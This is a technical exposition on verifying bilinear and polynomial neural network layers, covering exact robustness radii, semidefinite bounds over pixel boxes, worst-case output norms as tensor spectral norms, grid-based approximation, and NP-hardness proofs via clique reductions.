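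A point where c and k tie is not on the border between them if a third class beats both. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) proves that counting such points does not make the radius too small. Suppose that, at the point nearest to x₀ on any of the surfaces, some class ℓ had a higher logit than c. Since c is ahead of ℓ at x₀, c and ℓ must tie somewhere on the straight line between x₀ and that point. That tie would be closer to x₀ than the nearest point, which is a contradiction.

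The trust-region formula gives each distance as the smallest ε at which the rival's largest possible lead reaches zero. In the worked example, let y be the lead of class 2 over class 1. At (0, 1), y is −1, so the classifier predicts class 1. For ε of at least 1/3, the largest lead in the ball is 2ε² − 2/3, which reaches zero at ε = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. This matches the geometric distance, since y is zero on the two lines x₂ = ±√2·x₁, which are both 0.577 from (0, 1). The centred-ball bound, 2(1 + ε)², is positive for every ε, so it cannot certify any radius.

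Without biases, every logit is zero when the input is zero. All the surfaces therefore pass through the origin, and the safe radius cannot exceed ‖x₀‖.

The digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues fit this description, because they put only linear maps before and after the bilinear layer. Each logit is a quadratic form in the pixels, and each image has nine surfaces to check. Each of the 45 pairs of digits needs one eigendecomposition, which can be reused for every image. Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to build masks that fool these classifiers, but did not compute safe radii.

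Alexandr and colleagues computed exact radii for small networks that square or cube each hidden unit. The squared version is a quadratic layer (W = V) with biases. Their method, homotopy continuation, starts from equations with known solutions and gradually deforms them into the equations for the nearest boundary point, following every complex solution. They tested it on 160 inputs with eight entries and two classes. For 80 of these inputs, they had trained the network to misclassify a point at 98% to 100% of the distance being tested, and the method correctly certified none of them. It took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per input for the quadratic networks and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds for the cubic ones.

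The tests check for false certificates, but with two classes there is only one surface, so they do not test taking the minimum over several surfaces. They are also very small. Larger tests are possible for quadratic networks, since the one-variable search needs only an eigendecomposition and can handle thousands of inputs. The cubic case is harder. According to a formula that Alexandr and colleagues prove, a typical quadratic boundary with eight inputs and ten hidden units has 16 complex candidates for the nearest point, while a cubic one has 765. The quadratic count grows in proportion to the smaller of the two widths, while the cubic count grows exponentially.

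General-purpose verification software does less well on such problems. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) proved that 22 polynomial-network problems were robust, then gave them to five leading programs. With ten minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN certified 16 and NeuralSAT certified 11. The other three certified none, two of them because they did not support this kind of network.

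### Within a box of pixel ranges

Image classifiers are often tested against changes of up to ε in every pixel at once. The allowed images then form a box rather than a ball. For an image with n pixels, the corners of the box are ε√n from its centre, or 28ε for a 784-pixel digit, so a ball large enough to contain the box also contains much larger changes to individual pixels.

Even with a single output, maximizing over a box is NP-hard. To see why, take a graph, which is a set of n points with edges joining some of the pairs. The maximum cut problem asks how to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each edge {i, j} a hidden unit that computes (xᵢ − xⱼ)/2 twice and multiplies the results, and let the output add up all the units:

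xᵀQx = Σ over edges of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4.

The interaction matrix Q is the graph's Laplacian divided by 4. The Laplacian's diagonal entries are the number of edges at each point, and its off-diagonal entries are −1 for pairs joined by an edge and 0 for other pairs. If every xᵢ is 1 or −1, the signs divide the points into two groups. Only edges between the groups contribute to the output, and each adds 1, so the output is the number of edges in the cut.

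Over the box −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, the output reaches its maximum at a corner. The output is a convex function, so when one entry varies and the others stay fixed, it is largest at one end of that entry's range. Moving each entry in turn to its best end leads to a corner without lowering the output. The layer's maximum is therefore exactly the maximum cut, and an efficient method for exact bounds on boxes would solve an NP-hard problem. The same holds for pixels between 0 and 1 if the Laplacian is not divided by 4.

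A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently to any desired accuracy, gives an upper bound instead. It looks for non-negative numbers y₁, …, yₙ with the smallest possible sum such that diag(y) − Q is positive semidefinite. For every x in the box,

xᵀQx ≤ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ² ≤ Σᵢ yᵢ.

The numbers yᵢ are a certificate that a Cholesky factorisation can check. If λ_max is positive, setting every yᵢ to λ_max gives nλ_max, the bound from the surrounding ball, so the best choice of yᵢ is never worse than that bound. For the maximum cut of a triangle, the best choice is yᵢ = ¾, which gives a bound of 2.25, while the true maximum is 2.

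How far the semidefinite bound can be from the truth depends on Q:

- For graph Laplacians, including those with non-negative edge weights, Goemans and Williamson proved in 1995 that the true maximum is at least 0.878 times the bound.
- For any positive semidefinite Q, the factor is 2/π ≈ 0.637, which Nesterov proved in 1998. The survey *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) points out that the bound can therefore be up to 57% too high, and that the factor is the best possible for the whole class. *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (2021) gives better factors when the relaxation has a solution of low rank.
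- For an arbitrary symmetric Q, *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) cites a proof that the bound is at most 2 log(2n) times the maximum. For a 784-pixel image this is about 14.7. Some growth with log n is unavoidable for this relaxation.

Differences between logits usually have eigenvalues of both signs, so in general only the logarithmic guarantee applies to them. This guarantee extends to a box around an image x₀, where the output also has a linear term 2gᵀd. Multiplying this term by an extra variable s between −1 and 1 doesn't change the maximum. The expression is linear in s, so its maximum occurs at s = 1 or s = −1, and flipping the signs of s and d together turns a maximum at s = −1 into one at s = 1. The guarantee, with n + 1 in place of n, then applies to the largest increase over the output at x₀.

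Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can close the gap completely, because none can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum cut. *Semidefinite Relaxations of Products of Nonnegative Forms on the Sphere* (2021) cites this result from Håstad. For quadratic forms with eigenvalues of both signs, *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2020) reports a smaller limit of 11/13, due to Charikar and Wirth.

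These are worst cases, and small boxes around real images can be much easier. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, tested networks that include bilinear layers with a bias on one side. To bound the correct class's lead from below, they add the term α Σᵢ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ), where pixel zᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ. This term is never positive inside the box, and a large enough α makes the sum convex and so easy to minimize. For a quadratic form whose smallest eigenvalue λ_min is negative, α = −λ_min is enough. If each of the n pixels has a range of width 2ε, the added term lowers the result by at most αnε², so the bound gets tighter as the box shrinks. When the bound is too loose to give an answer, the algorithm splits the box in two and tries again on each half.

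The table shows their results for bilinear networks with 16 hidden units, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and a limit of 60 seconds per problem. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while CIFAR10 and STL10 contain colour photographs. Gurobi is a commercial solver that can also find exact answers to these problems.

| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided | Time (s) | Gurobi's time (s) |
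| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.013 | 961 | 890 | 71 | 0 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 961 | 267 | 682 | 12 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 1/255 | 460 | 277 | 183 | 0 | 1.0 | 250 |
| CIFAR10 | 4/255 | 460 | 28 | 427 | 5 | 0.9 | 88 |
| STL10 | 1/255 | 362 | 113 | 246 | 3 | 3.6 | out of memory |

Gurobi ran out of memory on STL10 because it needs the full matrix Q, which has about 764 million entries for these images. The algorithm of Abad Rocamora and colleagues works directly with W, V and P.

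Bounding each operation separately is much weaker. On a larger convolutional network of degree 2, with CIFAR10 pixels changing by up to 1/255, Abad Rocamora and colleagues proved that 44.4% of test images were correctly classified and robust. Attacks showed that the true figure was at most 44.6%. The same procedure certified no images when it used simple interval arithmetic instead of their bound.

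The estimate of α comes from the power method, which can give too low a value, so a fully rigorous version would need a safety margin.

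## How large can the whole output vector be?

The worst-case output norm is the largest eigenvalue found among the interaction matrices of all output directions. The proof starts from the fact that the length of a vector y is the largest value of uᵀy over unit vectors u, which u = y/‖y‖ attains. Write N for the worst-case output norm, and let x and u range over unit vectors. Then

N = maxₓ ‖f(x)‖ = maxₓ maxᵤ uᵀf(x) = maxᵤ maxₓ xᵀQ_u x = maxᵤ λ_max(Q_u).

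The third step only swaps the order of two maximisations, which never changes the result. Replacing u with −u changes the sign of Q_u, so N is also the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q_u over all u.

We can check this with the earlier example f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₁²). For u = (cos θ, sin θ), the matrix Q_u has rows (sin θ, ½cos θ) and (½cos θ, 0), and its eigenvalues are ½(sin θ + 1) and ½(sin θ − 1). Their largest value is 1, at θ = 90°, which agrees with the exact bound found earlier.

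The search over u is the hard part. One natural method starts from some input x, points u along f(x), replaces x with the eigenvector of Q_u whose eigenvalue has the largest magnitude, and repeats the last two steps. The output norm never falls, but the search can stop improving before it reaches the maximum. For f(x) = (x₁², 2x₂²), a search that starts at (1, 0) stays there with an output norm of 1, although (0, 1) gives 2. Hu, Jiang and Li (2023), in *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm*, note that iterative methods of this kind run much faster than global ones but usually converge only to local optima. These iterative methods therefore give lower bounds on N.

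### Why N is the spectral norm of the interaction tensor

The spectral norm of B is the largest value of xᵀQ_u y over unit vectors u, x and y. Here x and y can differ, while a bilinear layer always puts the same x in both input slots, so one might expect the spectral norm to be larger than N.

Allowing x and y to differ doesn't increase the maximum, because Q_u is symmetric. For a fixed u, the maximum of xᵀQ_u y over independent x and y is the spectral norm of Q_u. Setting both x and y to the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue attains this value up to sign, and reversing u fixes the sign if it is negative. Maximising over u therefore gives N whether or not x and y are required to be equal.

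Two different unit vectors can reach the same maximum as two equal ones. If Q = diag(1, −1), then x = (1, 1)/√2 and y = (1, −1)/√2 give xᵀQy = 1, the same as (1, 0) in both slots. Friedland (2011), in *Best rank one approximation of real symmetric tensors can be chosen symmetric*, states that for a symmetric matrix such ties occur exactly when the largest and smallest eigenvalues are λ and −λ. Banach proved in 1938 that a symmetric form with any number of slots can reach its largest absolute value over unit vectors with the same vector in every slot.

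The tensor norm N also matters for interpretability, because a single hidden unit can approximate most of B when N is large relative to the Frobenius norm ‖B‖. The smallest squared error in approximating B by a single product of three vectors is ‖B‖² − N². By the symmetry argument, the best such product can have the same vector v in both input slots, so it describes a layer with one hidden unit and output N(vᵀx)²u.

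### The set of possible outputs

The set of outputs f(x) over all unit vectors x is called the joint numerical range of the interaction matrices. N is the distance from the origin to the farthest point of this set.

For each direction u, the eigenvalue bound uᵀy ≤ λ_max(Q_u) confines the outputs y to a half-space. The top eigenvector of Q_u gives an output on the boundary, so the half-space can't be any smaller. The intersection of these half-spaces over all u is the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them. As a function of u, λ_max(Q_u) is the hull's support function.

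The set of outputs may not be convex, but replacing it with its convex hull doesn't change N, because each point of the hull is a weighted average of outputs and can't be longer than the longest of them. N is still hard to compute over the hull because distance from the origin is a convex function, and maximising a convex function over a convex set can produce many local maxima, one for each place where the hull bulges outwards. Finding the farthest point in one given direction takes a single eigenvalue problem, but finding the farthest point over all directions is NP-hard in general, as the next section shows.

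The layer f(x) = (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂) shows how much the separate bounds can lose. Each output ranges from −1 to 1 on unit vectors, so the coordinate bounds confine the outputs to a square whose corners are at distance √2. But

(x₁² − x₂²)² + (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² + x₂²)²,

so every unit input produces an output of length exactly 1. If x = (cos φ, sin φ), then f(x) = (cos 2φ, sin 2φ), and the joint numerical range is the unit circle. The eigenvalues agree: Q_u has rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (sin θ, −cos θ), and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1 for every θ.

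The same layer shows why symmetrising matters here too. If one off-diagonal entry of the second matrix holds the whole coefficient 2 of x₁x₂, the output for separate inputs x and y is (x₁y₁ − x₂y₂, 2x₁y₂). At x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), this has length 2, twice the true worst case.

### Two outputs

With two outputs, u = (cos θ, sin θ), and only one number is left to search over:

N = max over 0° ≤ θ < 180° of the largest absolute eigenvalue of cos θ · Q₁ + sin θ · Q₂.

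Half a turn is enough because opposite directions have the same absolute eigenvalues. This quantity is the numerical radius of the complex matrix Q₁ + iQ₂. The function of θ can have several peaks, so an algorithm that climbs only one may miss the highest. *Convergence rate analysis and improved iterations for numerical radius computation* (Mitchell, 2020) compares two methods that always find the highest peak.

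Uhlig's 2009 cutting-plane method uses the half-planes described above to build a polygon that contains the outputs. The polygon's farthest corner from the origin gives an upper bound on N, and the longest output found so far gives a lower bound. Each step cuts off the farthest corner with a new half-plane, which requires solving one eigenvalue problem. The method can converge very quickly, but Mitchell proves that the computation it needs grows sharply with the required accuracy when the outputs fill a disc centred at the origin.

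In the circle example, four half-planes give the square and a bound of √2 ≈ 1.414, eight give an octagon and a bound of 1.082, and sixteen give a bound of 1.020. Each doubling divides the error by about four, so getting within one part in a million takes about 2,200 half-planes.

Mengi and Overton's level-set method, from 2005, starts from a guess γ that is no higher than N. It solves an eigenvalue problem of size 2n to find every angle at which γ is an eigenvalue of the combined matrix. These angles bound the intervals where the function exceeds γ. The method evaluates the function at the midpoints of those intervals, raises γ to the highest value found, and repeats. Mitchell adds a local search at each step, so the method often has to solve only one of the slow size-2n problems. He also combines the two methods into a hybrid that stays efficient in all cases.

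Rounding errors can make the level-set test stop too early. Near the maximum, pairs of the relevant eigenvalues merge and become very sensitive to error, so the computation can miss an interval. A proof can use the polygon instead. A list of angles, with a Cholesky check of the half-plane at each angle, certifies the bound given by the polygon's farthest corner.

Brickman (1961), in *On the field of values of a matrix*, proved that the joint numerical range of two quadratic forms on the unit sphere is convex if there are at least three inputs. Damm and Faßbender (2019), in *Simultaneous hollowisation, joint numerical range, and stabilization by noise*, use the circle example to show that this condition is necessary. With two inputs, no unit vector makes x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂ both zero, so the centre of the circle is not a possible output. If we add a third input that neither output uses, the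 first two inputs can have any combined length from 0 to 1, so the outputs cover the whole disc.

Convexity lets us determine which pairs of outputs the layer can produce, although it doesn't change N. With at least three inputs, a target pair is either the output of some unit vector or lies outside one of the half-planes, in which case a single eigenvalue bound proves that no unit vector produces it. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Hidden Convexity of the Joint Range of Three Quadratic Forms and Applications*, prove that the set of upper limits three quadratic forms can meet at once is convex if one of the forms is convex. With ‖x‖² as the third form, their result covers the one-sided question of whether some vector in a ball keeps two outputs below given levels, for any number of inputs.

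With three outputs, the set of output vectors from unit inputs can fail to be convex. Hoang and Nguyen give the example f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁). The product of its three outputs is (x₁x₂x₃)², which is never negative. The points (−½, 0, 0), (0, −½, 0) and (0, 0, −½) are all outputs of unit vectors, but their average, (−⅙, −⅙, −⅙), cannot be an output because its product is negative. Any half-space that contains all the outputs also contains this average, because it lies in their convex hull. The layer's worst-case norm is still easy to find. It is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, attained at x = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Combining the separate coordinate bounds of ½ gives a looser bound of 0.866.

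### A grid of directions

For three or more outputs, the directions u fill a sphere instead of a circle, and one can check a finite grid of them. Suppose that every direction lies within an angle θ < 90° of some grid direction or its opposite. Let G be the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q_g over all grid directions g. Then

G ≤ N ≤ G/cos θ.

The first inequality holds because G is a maximum over fewer directions. For the second, let x* be a worst-case input, so f(x*) has length N, and pick a grid direction g within an angle θ of f(x*) or −f(x*). The absolute value of the output along g is at least N cos θ and at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q_g, which is at most G.

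The coordinate axes form a crude grid. In m dimensions, every direction is within an angle of arccos(1/√m) of the nearest axis, so N ≤ √m · G. In the circle example, this factor is √2. Adding the two diagonals reduces θ to 22.5° and the factor to 1.082, the same as for the octagon.

Hu and colleagues use a finer grid modelled on latitude and longitude, describing each direction by m − 1 angles that are multiples of 180°/q. They prove that cos θ is then at least 1 − π²(m − 1)/(8q²), and that covering half the sphere takes ((q − 1)ᵐ − 1)/(q − 2) directions when q is at least 3. A relative error of ε requires q to be about √(π²(m − 1)/(8ε)), so the number of eigenvalue problems grows roughly like (1.23(m − 1)/ε)^((m−1)/2).

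The table lists the number of directions from this formula and the times Hu and colleagues measured on random m × 50 × 50 tensors. Their tensors were not symmetric, so they computed singular values instead of eigenvalues. They left out runs that needed more than a million directions or ten hours.

| Outputs m | Directions for 10% error | Time | Directions for 1% error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
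| 2 | 4 | 0.07 seconds | 12 | 0.09 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 0.16 seconds | 241 | 2.4 seconds |
| 4 | 259 | 2.8 seconds | 7,240 | 99 seconds |
| 5 | 2,801 | 47 seconds | 245,411 | 37 minutes |
| 6 | 19,608 | 7 minutes | 8,308,825 | — |
| 7 | 299,593 | 1.9 hours | 402,321,277 | — |

The guarantees are somewhat pessimistic. On 4 × 10 × 10 tensors whose norms Hu and colleagues knew in advance, the actual error was typically about a third of the guaranteed bound. This is partly because the grid crowds directions together near the poles. Randomly chosen directions gave smaller errors once the error was below about 0.3%, but a random set has no proven θ and therefore gives no proven upper bound.

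The running time depends much less on the number of inputs than on the number of outputs. For the hypothetical LLaMA-3-8B with bilinear layers, at a trillion operations per second, finding and certifying the eigenvalues for one direction takes about 0.14 seconds once the matrices Q₁, …, Q_m are in memory. A bound within 1% would take about 17 minutes for four outputs, 9 hours for five and 13 days for six.

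Every grid has this growth. The directions within an angle θ of g or −g cover at most a fraction sin^(m−1) θ of the sphere, so any grid needs at least 1/sin^(m−1) θ directions. Getting within 1% for the ten logits of a digit classifier takes at least 45 million directions, and the latitude-longitude grid needs about 48 trillion. Even a bound within a factor of 2, which allows θ = 60°, takes at least 1.5 million directions for 100 outputs and more than 10²⁵⁵ for 4,096. *Approximating Tensor Norms via Sphere Covering* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that if the number of directions grows only polynomially with m, the best guaranteed cos θ shrinks in proportion to √(ln m/m).

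### Layers that need a smaller grid

The number of grid directions needed depends on the dimension of the space that the output vectors span. Every output vector of a bilinear layer is a combination of the columns of P, so it is enough to place the grid in the space those columns span. A layer with 4,096 outputs but only three hidden units needs no more directions than a layer with three outputs. *Estimating operator norms using covering nets* (Brandão and Harrow, 2015) describes earlier algorithms that exploit low rank in a similar way, using grids whose size is exponential in the rank.

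A grid also works when the outputs lie only approximately in a few dimensions. We can flatten B into an m × n² matrix and take its singular value decomposition, which Pearce and colleagues suggest as a way to find a layer's most important output directions. Let N_r be the worst-case norm of the output's projection onto the top r directions. For a unit input, the rest of the output has length at most σ, the (r+1)th singular value. By Pythagoras, N² ≤ N_r² + σ², so a grid in r dimensions is enough if σ is small.

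A layer with many outputs but few inputs is also easy to bound. The two input slots may hold different vectors without changing the maximum, so the grid can go on the first slot. For a fixed x, the map from y to the vector with entries xᵀQₖy is linear, and its largest singular value replaces the eigenvalue of Q_g used before. The same bound G/cos θ holds, but the size of the grid now depends on n instead of m.

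### Exact methods for a fixed number of outputs

The computation a grid requires grows as a power of 1/ε, so each extra digit of accuracy multiplies it. Hu and colleagues also prove that, when one dimension of the tensor is fixed, there is an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the other two dimensions and the number of digits required.

Their idea is to turn the maximisation into a question about whether some equations have a solution. For a bilinear layer, one can ask whether its squared output norm ever equals α on the unit sphere. This is the same as asking whether the system

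xᵀQₖx = t·yₖ for k = 1, …, m, ‖x‖² = t², ‖y‖² = αt²

has a solution in x, y and t other than all zeros. If t were zero, x and y would be zero too, so any nonzero solution can be divided by t. The result is a unit input x/t with output y/t, whose squared length is α. The squared output norm varies continuously over the sphere, so it takes every value between its minimum and N². One can therefore find N² by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

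An algorithm by Barvinok decides whether such a system has a solution. For p unknowns and q quadratic equations, it takes about p^(O(q²)) operations, where O(q²) means at most a constant times q². With two outputs there are four equations, so q² is 16. Even if the constant were 1, a layer with 512 inputs would take about 10⁴³ operations. Hu and colleagues call the method impractical.

Grigoriev and Pasechnik's *Polynomial-time computing over quadratic maps I* states that one can compute the exact optimum of a polynomial of degree d in k quadratic functions of n variables with (dn)^(O(k)) operations. Here the polynomial is the sum of the squared outputs, so d = 2, and the length constraint adds one quadratic function to the m outputs, so k = m + 1. The exponent is therefore proportional to m instead of m², but the method still takes exponential time for a typical transformer layer, which has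 as many outputs as inputs.

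## Why is the worst-case output norm NP-hard to compute?

The worst-case output norm N is hard to compute because a bilinear layer can encode the clique problem. A clique in a graph is a set of points that all have edges to one another, and finding the size of the largest one is a standard NP-hard problem. For any graph, one can write down a layer whose N determines that size. A fast method for computing N would therefore also be a fast way to find the size of the largest clique.

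### A layer built from a graph

Take a graph with n points. Give the layer one input per point and one output per edge, and let the output for the edge {i, j} be √2·xᵢxⱼ. Each output needs a single hidden unit: its row of W picks out xᵢ, its row of V picks out xⱼ, and P multiplies the product by √2. Then

‖f(x)‖² = 2 Σ over edges of xᵢ²xⱼ² = yᵀAy, with yᵢ = xᵢ²,

where A is the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of points joined by an edge and 0 elsewhere. If x has length 1, the numbers yᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such y is the simplex, and every point of it comes from some unit input. N² is therefore the maximum of yᵀAy over the simplex. It helps to think of y as one unit of weight spread over the points of the graph, with each edge contributing twice the product of the weights at its ends.

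Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that this maximum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the number of points in the largest clique, so N² = 1 − 1/ω.

Small cases are easy to check. For a single edge, 2y₁y₂ is largest at y₁ = y₂ = ½, where it equals ½. For a triangle, equal weights of ⅓ give three products of 1/9, and twice their sum is ⅔. For a cycle of five points, equal weights of 1/5 give only 2/5, while putting half the weight on each end of one edge and none on the other three points gives ½.

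| Graph | Edges | ω | N² | N | Bound from combining separate outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single edge | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.816 | 1.225 |
| 5-cycle | 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.707 | 1.581 |
| Triangle with an extra point attached to each of two corners | 5 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.816 | 1.581 |

Each output, taken separately, has the same exact bound in every graph, √2/2 ≈ 0.707, because its interaction matrix has √2/2 in two off-diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. The last two graphs in the table have the same numbers of points and edges and the same five separate bounds, but different worst-case norms, so the difficulty lies entirely in how the outputs combine.

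A largest clique also determines the best output direction. For a unit direction u, the matrix Q_u has the entry u_{ij}/√2 in the two positions for edge {i, j}, so its Frobenius norm is 1. N is therefore the largest eigenvalue of any symmetric matrix with Frobenius norm 1 whose nonzero entries all lie on edges. The best choice spreads u evenly over the edges of a largest clique and gives every other edge zero. For the triangle, this gives off-diagonal entries of 1/√6 and a top eigenvalue of 2/√6 ≈ 0.816.

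### Why the maximum depends on the largest clique

The Motzkin–Straus theorem has a short proof, and *Discrete-to-Continuous Extensions* (2021) uses the same idea for a more general result. Suppose two points i and j both carry weight but have no edge between them. If we move an amount t of weight from j to i, yᵀAy changes linearly with t because it has no yᵢyⱼ term. Moving all the weight from one of the two points to the better one therefore cannot lower yᵀAy. Each such move leaves one fewer point with weight, so after at most n − 1 moves, the points that still carry weight form a clique, say of size k.

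On a clique, every pair of different points has an edge, so

yᵀAy = (Σᵢ yᵢ)² − Σᵢ yᵢ² = 1 − Σᵢ yᵢ² ≤ 1 − 1/k,

with equality when the k weights are equal. The largest possible k is ω, which proves the theorem.

In the 5-cycle, with the points numbered in order and a weight of 0.2 on each, yᵀAy is 0.4. Moving all of point 3's weight to point 1 leaves the value at 0.4. Moving point 2's weight to point 5 raises it to 0.48, and moving point 4's weight to point 1 leaves it at 0.48. Points 1 and 5 now have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and making these equal raises yᵀAy to 0.5.

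These moves lead to a clique, but not necessarily the largest one. Adding an output xᵢ²/√2 for each point, which puts ½ in every diagonal entry of A, can make a search get stuck at a smaller clique. *Solving the Maximum Clique Problem with Symmetric Rank-One Nonnegative Matrix Approximation* (2015) cites a proof that, with this change, every local maximum corresponds to a maximal clique, one that no other point can join. If the graph consists of a triangle and a separate edge, the edge gives a local maximum with output norm 0.866, while the triangle gives the true maximum of 0.913. The alternating search from the previous section never leaves the edge if it starts there.

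### What the reduction proves

P is the class of yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this graph have a clique of k points?" is in NP because a list of the k points is a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as the clique question, is called NP-complete.

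Suppose, then, that someone had a polynomial-time test of whether N² ≥ q for a given layer and number q. To find out whether a graph has a clique of k points, one could build its layer and test whether N² ≥ 1 − 1/k. The layer has at most n(n − 1)/2 outputs, and writing down its weights takes polynomial time. The whole procedure would therefore answer an NP-complete question in polynomial time, so the test is NP-hard. (To avoid storing the irrational number √2, one can use two copies of the output xᵢxⱼ for each edge. All the weights are then 0 or 1, and N² is the same.)

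In the reduction, a graph layer satisfies the upper bound N² ≤ 1 − 1/k exactly when its graph has no clique of k + 1 points. If every true bound of this kind had a certificate checkable in polynomial time, so would every true statement that a graph has no clique of a given size. NP would then equal co-NP, the class of yes/no questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. Researchers believe that the two classes differ but have not proved it, as Lim (2013) explains in *Self-concordance is NP-hard*. If they do differ, some layers have exact bounds for which no short proof exists. For a single output direction, by contrast, a Cholesky factorisation always certifies a bound slightly above the true maximum.

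### Hillar and Lim's theorem

This problem's hardness is best known as a theorem about tensors. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2013; first released in 2009) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether the spectral norm of a three-way tensor equals a given number, which can be any fixed positive rational number, such as 1.

Their proof also uses cliques. In the language of layers, they take two outputs xᵢxⱼ for each edge and add l identical outputs ‖x‖²/l, where l is a whole number to be chosen. On unit inputs, the additional outputs contribute l · (1/l²) = 1/l to the squared length, so

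N² = 1 − 1/ω + 1/l.

The norm is exactly 1 when l = ω, more than 1 when l is smaller, and less than 1 when l is larger. One can therefore find ω, the size of the largest clique, by checking only whether the norm is 1 for each l from 1 to n.

All the slices of these tensors are symmetric matrices, so the tensors are already interaction tensors of bilinear layers. The proof relies on the previous section's result that the two input slots can hold the same vector when the slices are symmetric. Hillar and Lim derive this result by treating a form with four slots as fully symmetric, which isn't true in general, but the eigenvector argument doesn't need that assumption.

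They also proved that the spectral norm stays NP-hard for fully symmetric tensors, in which all three indices are interchangeable. Such a tensor describes a layer with as many outputs as inputs, and up to a constant factor the outputs are the partial derivatives of a single cubic polynomial. One such cubic has a variable uᵢ for each point of a graph and a variable w_{ij} for each edge:

C(u, w) = Σ over edges of uᵢuⱼw_{ij}.

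Lim's calculation of its maximum has two steps:

1. If u and w each have length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best w is proportional to the list of products uᵢuⱼ. The value of C is then the square root of Σ uᵢ²uⱼ² over the edges. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, its largest square is ½(1 − 1/ω).
2. If u and w together have length 1, with squared lengths β and 1 − β, the value shrinks by the factor β√(1 − β). This factor is largest at β = ⅔, where it equals 2/(3√3).

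The maximum of C² over unit vectors is therefore (2/27)(1 − 1/ω). Lim derived this while correcting a similar formula in an unpublished manuscript by Nesterov. Other papers had copied the wrong constant from that manuscript. By Banach's theorem, the layer formed by the partial derivatives of C has a worst-case norm N equal to three times the maximum of C, so N² = ⅔(1 − 1/ω). For a single edge, the layer is (u₂w, u₁w, u₁u₂) and N is 1/√3. This is the three-output example from the previous section, apart from the names and order of its outputs.

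### From any tensor to a layer

A general three-way tensor has slices A₁, …, A_m that need not be symmetric or even square. One can still turn it into a layer. If the slices are p × q matrices, split the input into a vector x with p entries and a vector z with q entries, and let output k be xᵀA_k z. Its interaction matrix is

Q_k = ½ [[0, A_k], [A_kᵀ, 0]],

that is, half of A_k in the top right block, half of its transpose in the bottom left block, and zeros elsewhere.

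The tensor's spectral norm is the largest output norm when x and z each have length 1. In the layer, the whole input has length 1, so ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² = 1 and ‖x‖‖z‖ is at most ½, with equality when x and z are equally long. The layer's worst-case norm is therefore exactly half the tensor's spectral norm, and computing it is as hard as computing the spectral norm of a general three-way tensor. Any result that rules out a given relative accuracy for such tensors also rules it out for layers, because halving both the estimate and the true value leaves the relative error unchanged.

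The layer never needs more hidden units than the smallest of pq, mp and mq. Using one unit for each product xᵢzⱼ takes pq units. Using one unit to multiply xᵢ by the inner product of z with the i-th row of A_k takes mp units in total, and doing the same with columns takes mq. A graph layer with one output per edge needs exactly one hidden unit per edge. It can't use fewer because its outputs are linearly independent, and h hidden units can produce at most h linearly independent outputs.

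### Layers with the proportions of a transformer

A graph with n points can have almost n²/2 edges, so the layer built from it may have far more hidden units than inputs. Feed-forward layers in transformers have fixed proportions. Those in the language models of Pearce and colleagues, for example, have four hidden units per input and as many outputs as inputs. This raises the question of whether the problem is easier under such a restriction.

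The problem remains NP-hard when the layer must have a particular shape, because one can pad the graph layer to that shape. Suppose the graph has 100 points and 2,000 edges. Adding 1,900 inputs that no hidden unit reads brings the number of inputs to 2,000, which matches the number of outputs. Adding 6,000 hidden units with zero weights then brings the number of hidden units to 8,000. The worst-case norm stays the same, because an input of fixed length can't produce a larger output by having nonzero values in the unused entries. The padded layer is larger only by a polynomial factor, and the same construction works for any fixed ratio of hidden units to inputs.

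Real layers don't have thousands of weights that are exactly zero, but this makes no difference either. The norms for different clique sizes are separated by gaps of order 1/n². One can add a sufficiently tiny random number to every weight and still read off ω from the norm. Setting W = V doesn't help, since

xᵢxⱼ = ¼(xᵢ + xⱼ)² − ¼(xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

so a quadratic layer can compute the same outputs with two hidden units per edge.

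### What NP-hardness leaves open

The theorem is about what happens as layers grow. In the graph layers, the number of outputs grows with the graph, and for any fixed number of outputs there is a polynomial-time algorithm, described in the previous section. NP-hardness by itself implies nothing about how hard the norm is to compute for layers of a fixed size. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs can encode any graph of 91 points, which has at most 4,095 edges. Tarjan and Trojanowski's 1977 algorithm finds the largest clique in a graph of n points in roughly 2^(n/3) steps, or about a billion for 91 points. Most layers of that size do not come from such a small graph, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard they are.

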